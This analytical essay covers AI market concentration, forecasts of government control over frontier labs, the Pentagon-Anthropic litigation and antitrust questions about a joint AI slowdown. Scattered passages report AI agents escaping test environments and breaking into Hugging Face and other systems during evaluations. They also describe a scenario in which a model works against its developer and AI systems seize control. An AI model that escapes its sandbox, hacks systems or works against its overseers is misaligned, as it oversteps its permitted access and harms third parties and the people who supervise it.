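So far the market has kept up with training costs. In *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter article, You and Bye (2026) calculated that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Revenue therefore grew at least twelvefold in two years, while training costs would have grown about 9.5-fold at the earlier rate. Revenue differs from M because serving customers is expensive, and the companies' actual training costs may have grown faster than the old trend. Still, this revenue growth is a plausible reason why the industry did not shrink to one company.

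### Which arguments survived

The argument about fixed costs has held up best. In July 2017 Sutskever thought that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails released by OpenAI. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and very few companies can make commitments that large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) took the figure from Anthropic's filing with American regulators and reported that the company expects to incur about half of the total by the end of 2030.

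Much of that capacity will serve customers, however, which weakens the other half of the cost argument. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computing than a chatbot does for a short answer. If the cost of each answer in the earlier example rose from one cent to 20 cents, the average cost would be 30 cents with ten companies and 21 cents with one. The ten companies' average cost would then be 43 per cent higher than the single company's, instead of more than five times as high.

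The argument about data looks weaker than it did in 2023. Anthropic has no search engine, social network or video site, and it now has more revenue from AI models than OpenAI. The shortage of talent has probably both hindered and helped newcomers. They had to pay very high salaries, but the people they hired brought knowledge from their former employers, as Sernau had complained. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

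Korinek and Vipra added an argument in 2024 that nobody can settle yet. A company with better models can use them to write code and do research, which helps it build the next model sooner. If this advantage grows with each generation, one company could leave the others behind. Public rankings show no such lead, but they cover only the models that companies release, so a company could be further ahead than its customers can tell. Fortune (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave only selected users access to its most capable model because of the risk that hackers would misuse it.

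### Chips and computing capacity

Whether the AI industry is concentrated depends on which part of it one measures. The figures below come from Korinek and Vipra's 2024 paper, the OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, and reports of AI companies' revenue.

| Layer | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres | 98 per cent (estimate from early 2024) |
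| Computing capacity | Share of the three largest cloud providers | 74 per cent (2023) |
| Models | Developers of language models for cognitive tasks | 47 in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 |
| Models | Developers offering the best performance available at some price | 8, up from 2 three years earlier |
| Models | Annualised revenue of the two largest specialist developers | Anthropic $81 billion, OpenAI about $70 billion (late 2026) |

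The chip market is close to a monopoly by this measure, since Nvidia's 98 per cent share alone gives an index of 9,604. But that share covers only graphics processors and leaves out other AI chips, such as the ones Google designs. Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's chips. Including them would lower Nvidia's share but still show a very concentrated market. The companies that manufacture the chips and the machines for making them face even less competition.

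Three companies together hold 74 per cent of the cloud computing market, which is enough to show that it is concentrated. Even if they were the same size, which would minimise their contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, they would add 74²/3 = 1,825. That is above the American agencies' threshold of 1,800 before counting any other company. These shares are for 2023 and for cloud computing in general, so they are only a rough guide to who owns AI capacity now. Spending suggests that ownership remains concentrated. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

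Critics of these companies expected them to use their computing capacity to gain control of the AI laboratories. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate* (2023), Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, pointed to Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and in return Anthropic promised to use Amazon's cloud and chips and gave Amazon's engineers privileged access to its models. Korinek and Vipra also worried that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI.

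That hasn't happened. OpenAI now buys capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic buys from both Amazon and Google. As the laboratories grew, they became customers that no cloud provider wanted to lose. But they still depend on a small group of suppliers, several of which also own shares in them and sell competing models.

Having more computing capacity has not guaranteed higher sales. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by the newsletter writer taekim, reported that OpenAI was telling investors it had far more capacity than Anthropic, while Anthropic's chief executive was criticising competitors for spending recklessly. Anthropic later made larger commitments than OpenAI. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's comparison of the two companies, put Anthropic's commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion in late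 November.

### Models

The market for models looks very competitive if measured by the number of developers, but by revenue it looks like two large companies and some smaller ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which extrapolates recent sales to a full year, rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. In May 2026 it reached $47 billion and passed OpenAI's, which Tech Brew reported as an estimated $30 billion to $33 billion. Anthropic reported $81 billion at the end of October. The table's figure for OpenAI comes from Parekh and is less certain.

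It is impossible to calculate an exact concentration index because Google and other large companies do not publish comparable figures. But suppose that all the other developers together earned as much as OpenAI, and that each was too small to affect the index. Anthropic would have about 37 per cent of the market and OpenAI about 32 per cent, which alone would give an index of about 2,350. Even under this generous assumption, the market would be highly concentrated by American standards.

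It would also be a market whose leader had recently changed. In October 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, far above any other specialist AI laboratory. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic raised money in May at $965 billion. By late November, according to Parekh, both were worth about $1.2 trillion. Anthropic's position may not be secure either. The company warns in its filing that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

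The OECD's best evidence of competition comes from what it calls the AI economic frontier, the set of models for which no other model is as good for the same price or less. Drawing on work by Mert Demirer and colleagues (2025), the OECD finds that frontier positions last only a few months and that both large companies and specialised laboratories lose them. Its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026.

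Customers have benefited, but the number of developers on the frontier overstates how many compete for the most demanding work. A weak model can be on the frontier if it is cheap enough, so having eight developers there does not mean that all eight can match the best model. A model can also lose its place to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI updated its main model seven times between March 2023 and November 2024, in several cases just after a competitor had taken first place in the public ranking.

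Forecasts of industry structure rarely include explicit probabilities. Korinek and Vipra described how the market might tip but did not estimate how likely this was. Traders on Polymarket bet each month on which company's model will lead the public ranking that Korinek and Vipra used. The betting prices are useful forecasts of technology, but a company can gain or lose first place without any change in its ownership or sales, so the prices do not measure the chance that a laboratory will close, merge or lose half its customers.

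### Applications, mergers and licensing deals

The applications layer is the hardest to measure because it contains many separate markets. Thousands of companies sell products that use someone else's model, and few of them compete with each other. A legal research service and a coding assistant might both run on Anthropic's model Claude, but neither can replace the other. The OECD expects the main risks here to come from companies that operate in several layers and can favour their own products.

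Mergers and licensing deals have already joined some of the layers.

| Date | Companies | Form of the deal | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft and Inflection AI | $650 million licence, and Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff | A cloud provider absorbed a model developer's team |
| 2024 | Amazon and Adept, Google and Character.AI | Similar licences and hiring | Cloud providers absorbed two more teams |
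| December 2025 | Nvidia and Groq | Licence, reportedly for about $20 billion, and Nvidia hired senior staff | The leading chip designer gained a rival's technology |
| February 2026 | SpaceX and xAI | Merger | A rocket and satellite company gained a model developer and its data centres |
| August 2026 | SpaceX and Cursor | Purchase for $60 billion in shares | The same company gained a leading coding application |

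Korinek and Vipra called the 2024 deals "acquisitions-by-proxy", because the smaller company still exists but no longer has the people it needs to compete. They suggested that the founders had realised how few companies the market could support as training costs rose. If so, the shake-out that Korinek and Vipra expected did begin, but among the smaller laboratories. Licensing deals also make the change harder to see, because a count of firms still includes the one that lost its staff. Britain's competition authority still treated the Inflection deal as a merger in September 2024, then cleared it because Inflection had been too small to matter much as a competitor.

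SpaceX's deals were ordinary acquisitions and much larger. Its merger with xAI raised its value from $800 billion to $1.25 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In June, days after its initial public offering, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). SatNews reported on 13 August that SpaceX had finalized the regulatory procedures to close the deal (*SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition*, 2026), and the purchase was complete by 15 August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

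Before SpaceX bought it, Cursor bought models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own coding tools competed with it. After the sale, Cursor said it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" and could build stronger models that were cheaper to run (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). SpaceX now owns data centres, a family of models and an application with many professional users.

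SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a vertical integration, would barely change the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It might increase competition by giving Anthropic and OpenAI a stronger rival in coding. It could also reduce competition if SpaceX made Cursor favour SpaceX's own models and other developers lost an important way to reach programmers. A 2023 forecast that covered only the number of companies making frontier models, the most capable models of their time, would have missed the deal.

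## Forecasts of government control over frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Musk, Sernau, Korinek and Vipra all tried to work out which companies would lead in AI. Two other forecasts, from 2024 and 2025, considered whether the American government would take control of the leading companies. Both gave dates and causal steps, which is unusual for forecasts about ownership, but most of the dates fall in 2027 or later.

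### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (2024) predicted that AI would earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2025 or 2026. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents would start automating software engineering and other office work. Scientists, executives and officials would gradually agree that superintelligence was near. Then something would frighten them, perhaps an AI that hacked critical systems by itself or helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese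 spies in AI laboratories. In about 2026 or 2027, officials would start asking whether the country needed a new Manhattan Project, and such a project would be under way by some point between late 2026 and 2028.

Aschenbrenner relied on two historical comparisons. In early March 2020 many American officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks Congress had approved spending of more than 10 per cent of GDP. Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. These examples show that a government can be slow to respond and then act quickly. But he chose two cases in which the government eventually acted, so we cannot use them to estimate how often it ignores a warning altogether.

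Leopold Aschenbrenner expected there to be two or three leading developers, with security too weak to keep out a determined foreign government. He assumed that China would start a large programme of its own and try to steal American models. According to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he also predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

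He didn't think the government would necessarily nationalise the laboratories. They might instead have the kind of relationship with the Pentagon that Boeing and Lockheed have, or join the cloud companies and the government in a joint venture. The forecast is harder to score because almost any large defence contract could be said to fit it. He also made some clearer predictions: the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

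### The "AI 2027" scenario

The second forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that describes the next few years almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. To avoid singling out a real company, the group invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, with competitors three to nine months behind, and a leading Chinese company, DeepCent.

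In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain pulls ahead of other American companies by using its AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 China, which has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, starts to nationalise its AI research and merge its best teams around DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company. The Pentagon quietly begins contracting directly with OpenBrain in late 2026. In February 2027 the president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". After China steals OpenBrain's best model, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team.

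In the fictional scenario AI 2027, officials have a plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. They would take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 per cent. In October someone leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company, and the government responds by setting up a committee of officials and executives to oversee OpenBrain.

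The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to keep using the model, and the AI systems eventually take control from people. In the other, the president uses the act in November 2027 to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. The five companies' chief executives agree in exchange for a place in the combined project. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "soft nationalization". It would reduce the number of American developers at the frontier from six to one.

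The second ending should not count as a prediction that the government will nationalise the industry. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were substantially less certain about events after 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander said they did not expect full nationalisation, but did expect intense pressure on the companies once AI mastered cyberwarfare. He compared the companies' likely position to that of uranium miners.

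An important assumption in "AI 2027", a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is that the executive branch is basically the only body that could stop OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, because Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president. Vice-President JD Vance later said that he had read the scenario, so it may have influenced officials as well as described them.

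### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first open fight over control began with a contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin described the negotiations in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

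That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic removed most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

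Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

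Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth chose a ban over the Defense Production Act, announcing that defence contractors could do no business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He signed a formal determination on 3 March.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. The San Francisco case was about a procurement statute with a fairly narrow definition of supply-chain risk. The other was about a broader 2018 law, and went to the federal appeals court in Washington because only that court can review the law's use.

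The early rulings went in opposite directions. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March, and the government appealed on 2 April, according to a brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the other case. The Washington court then declined to suspend the second designation, Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, dated 8 April. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the risk of managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

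On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government justified its three actions only with a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose a sweeping ban on a critic. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, reported the ruling for Axios the same night.

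The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its supporters thought Lin had underestimated a real military problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that commanders face uncertainty when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

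The Washington court accepted a similar argument on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product in a way that denies the government its function. The majority held that such manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic could not switch off a copy of Claude that the Pentagon was already using, but it trained every new version. The judges reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. They also thought that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

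Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deliberate sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its terms, and warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being blacklisted. If she is right, the ruling gives the Pentagon influence over every AI company that wants its business.

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Hegseth welcomed the decision and that Lin's ruling against the first designation remained in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the court's ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November.

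Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full D.C. Circuit will probably grant the request in Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Appeals courts grant very few such requests, so the forecast depends on how closely this case resembles those three.

The ban has not stopped Anthropic from growing. Its contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about an eighth of 1 per cent of its annualised revenue at the end of October. Anthropic had warned the court of much larger losses if other customers left, but its revenue rose roughly ninefold between the end of 2025 and October 2026. Hegseth thought the Pentagon could also manage without Anthropic, and told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors to choose from. In *AI 2027*, the government had no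 comparable alternative to OpenBrain, because nobody else was close. Competition among the leading laboratories therefore made a ban a practical threat, and probably made compulsion less necessary.

### Other government action in 2026

Trump announced an AI task force on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner. He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The choice of an intelligence chief fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that security officials would become involved. But Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, the Associated Press reported, and in November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Roosevelt's first uranium committee did very little, so the task force could be the start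 of something larger or the government's whole response.

California took a different approach by suing OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court could order OpenAI to change its practices without affecting who owns it.

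On 16 October, Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and an official had recently acted against it without going to court first.

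The European Commission has the broadest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's turnover stayed at its recent annual rate of $81 billion, its maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests because the act exempts research.

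### Control without ownership

The owner of an AI company can normally choose its customers, set the terms of use, decide when to release a model, appoint the managers and keep the profits. A government can take over one of these powers and leave the rest with the owner. The table shows the main ways a government can do this and whether the two forecasts included them.

| Instrument | What the government gains | Example | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027* |
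|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Influence over terms of use | The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory orders | First claim on products or computing capacity | The threat to use the Defense Production Act | No | Yes |
| Licensing and market access | A say in whether a company can sell a model | The European Commission's new powers | Thought regulation would be too slow | Only in passing |
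| Liability | A way to make unsafe conduct expensive | California's suit against OpenAI | No | No |
| Export rules | A say in which countries get chips and models | Permission to sell some advanced Nvidia chips to China | Partly, as a non-proliferation agreement | Yes, but expected tighter rules |
| Equity | A share of profits, and sometimes votes | The proposals of June and July 2026 | Partly, as a joint venture | No, a joint committee instead |

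The forecasts did best on procurement and compulsory orders, which the federal executive controls. Both assumed that the leading company would mostly cooperate. Aschenbrenner expected laboratories to join the national effort more or less willingly. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the leading company, OpenBrain, works hard to stay on good terms with the White House. They recognised that using the Defense Production Act against unwilling chief executives would be a "political and legal nightmare", but in their story the executives agree to a deal. Neither forecast included a leading laboratory that refused the Pentagon's terms, lost its contract and won in court.

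The forecasts also paid little attention to governments outside Washington and Beijing. In *AI 2027*, European leaders hold summits and demand a pause but cannot make OpenBrain comply. The real European Commission can threaten a company's access to a very large market.

Export rules have loosened at times as well as tightened. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, giving up some government control over where the chips went in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

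### The argument over public ownership

In June and July 2026 the debate moved closer to government ownership, with proposals for the American government to take equity stakes in AI companies. It had done something similar in August 2025, when it agreed to buy nearly 10 per cent of the chip manufacturer Intel for $8.9 billion, without taking a seat on the board. At the price investors paid in May 2026, a tenth of Anthropic would have cost about $97 billion, unless the company exchanged the shares for something other than money.

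One argument for a government stake is that the public should share the profits of a technology that may replace many workers. A passive holding like the one in Intel would achieve this without government control. Aschenbrenner, however, argued for control. He thought superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that a chief executive should not command it, just as one should not command nuclear missiles. He also doubted that private companies could keep out Chinese spies or would slow down for safety while competing with each other. A minority stake would solve none of these problems, so his argument supports something much closer to a state project.

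Opponents can reply that a government with shares in one laboratory has a reason to favour it over competitors and regulate it gently. State ownership also does not remove commercial motives, as the British Post Office showed when it defended its telephone monopoly.

The more serious objection is that public ownership could give the same few people control of both the army and the most capable AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined that a president, as well as company executives, might be tempted to make the AI secretly loyal to himself. Aschenbrenner answers this objection by arguing that courts, laws and elections have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

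The Anthropic dispute gives both sides some evidence. A judge overruled the president and the Pentagon, as Aschenbrenner would hope, but her final judgment came six months after the ban, and another court upheld a parallel designation. The case also required an independent company willing to sue. If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have replaced Amodei, and the restrictions would probably have disappeared without a public argument.

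Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations of what AI will become. Leaving it with a few private companies looks reckless if it will soon decide wars. But if it remains mainly a very valuable commercial technology, contracts, liability and safety rules could deal with many of the same problems without giving one government so much power.

### What can be scored so far

| Claim | Forecast date | Position in early December 2026 |
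|---|---|---|
| Key American AI secrets leak to China (Aschenbrenner) | By June 2026 | Due, but public evidence cannot settle it |
| Officials consider a Manhattan Project for AI (Aschenbrenner) | About 2026 or 2027 | Not yet due |
| A government project is under way (Aschenbrenner) | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due, and the laboratories remain separate |
| China starts to merge its AI companies' research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | Apparently wrong, since Chinese companies still compete |
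| China's leading company is about six months behind (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | About right |
| The Pentagon contracts directly with a leading laboratory (*AI 2027*) | Late 2026 | Right, but it happened in July 2025 |
| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act (*AI 2027*) | August 2027 | Not yet due, though Hegseth threatened to use it in February 2026 |

Only four of these claims have reached their forecast dates, and one of those depends on secret information. Performance alone cannot show whether the Chinese models that trail American ones by a few months progressed through theft, published research, copying from the answers of American models, or good engineering.

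In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments respond to the AI race by each concentrating research in one company. So far neither appears to have done so. Several American companies have led at the frontier instead of one, which removes much of the reason to take data centres from the rest and give them to a single leader. The scenario's technology forecasts have held up better. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander credits his own team's scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, which did occur.

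Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly predicted that officials would consider using the Defense Production Act, but they were wrong about the reason. In their scenario, officials plan to use the act to combine the industry's computing capacity and stay ahead of China. Hegseth's threat to use it came eighteen months before that plan, and his aim was to remove two clauses from a contract.

Aschenbrenner expected a frightening demonstration, possibly an AI that hacked important systems by itself, to push Washington towards a national project. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In the following five months, Trump created a task force, California sued and the Commission prepared investigations, but no government merged the laboratories. The companies have not merged voluntarily either, although a proposal for a joint slowdown has raised the question of an antitrust exemption. This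 is only weak evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expected officials to react late. The forecast will have been wrong if the leading laboratories are still separate companies at the end of 2028 and Congress has not funded a joint project, even if the Pentagon has signed many AI contracts by then.

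## Antitrust law and the proposed joint slowdown of AI development, 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the leading AI laboratories to merge, and in one ending of *AI 2027* the president combines them. In September 2026 the heads of four laboratories publicly supported a milder idea, that the companies should stay separate but slow down together. Six days later a group of customers sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

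### The staff statement and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the end of the month (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The statement described companies as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, the policy analyst Dean Ball, said he and others wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). They expected progress to be even faster without a slowdown, because AI systems were beginning to help build their successors.

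Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first laboratory. The second faces the same choice.

| | The second laboratory slows down | The second laboratory races |
|---|---|---|
| The first laboratory slows down | 3 | 1 |
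| The first laboratory races | 4 | 2 |

The first laboratory gains a point by racing, whatever the second does. The same is true for the second, so both race and score 2, although both would have scored 3 by slowing down. For both to slow down, each needs some assurance that the other will too, such as an agreement or a law.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace" until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

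Dario Amodei published his own proposal on 12 September. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

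Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step would be "legally challenging". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

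Amodei also wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety research "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is much of the plan's appeal to the companies, but it also raises an antitrust concern, because companies usually form cartels to protect every member's commercial position.

### The reaction in Washington

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all wrote on the same day that they agreed AI development needed to slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Musk's full post was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Altman said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI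 Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*).

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, responded on 15 September. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported his view that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for an exemption and new regulations at the same time. He said this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Regulations could keep newcomers out, and an exemption would then let the companies already in the market cooperate.

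Some members of Congress were more sympathetic to an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported the attempt on 16 September. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill from Senators Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, that would create a narrow exemption for laboratories sharing information about threats. A senator could easily support that exemption and oppose one for a joint slowdown, because warning a competitor about a cyberattack is very different from agreeing with it on when to train the next model. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

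On 29 September technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge of self-regulation. Amodei later wrote that its recommended steps were similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. Signing such a pledge at the White House does not by itself protect companies from antitrust suits. The Supreme Court settled this in 1940, in a case against oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol. The companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme, but the Court held that officials could not excuse such an agreement by tacitly approving it.

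The day after the accord, the FTC announced an inquiry into AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) called it the first major American regulatory action since the reports of AI agents going rogue. The inquiry was about harm to consumers, not collusion, but customers were already suing the companies for agreeing to slow development.

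In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described a request for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but Amodei had written of a narrow waiver for conversations, which might not cover any agreement that came out of them.

### The customers' lawsuit

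Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed Buist v. Anthropic in a federal court in California on 18 September. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and asked to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that subscribers will get less for their money.

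The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The law protects both. The Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade covers only agreements, and the Supreme Court has held since the 1960s that competitors may lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They quote Amodei's view that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI would not wait for one. They also cite the July staff statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. However, the staff had asked governments to act, which is closer to lobbying than to a private agreement.

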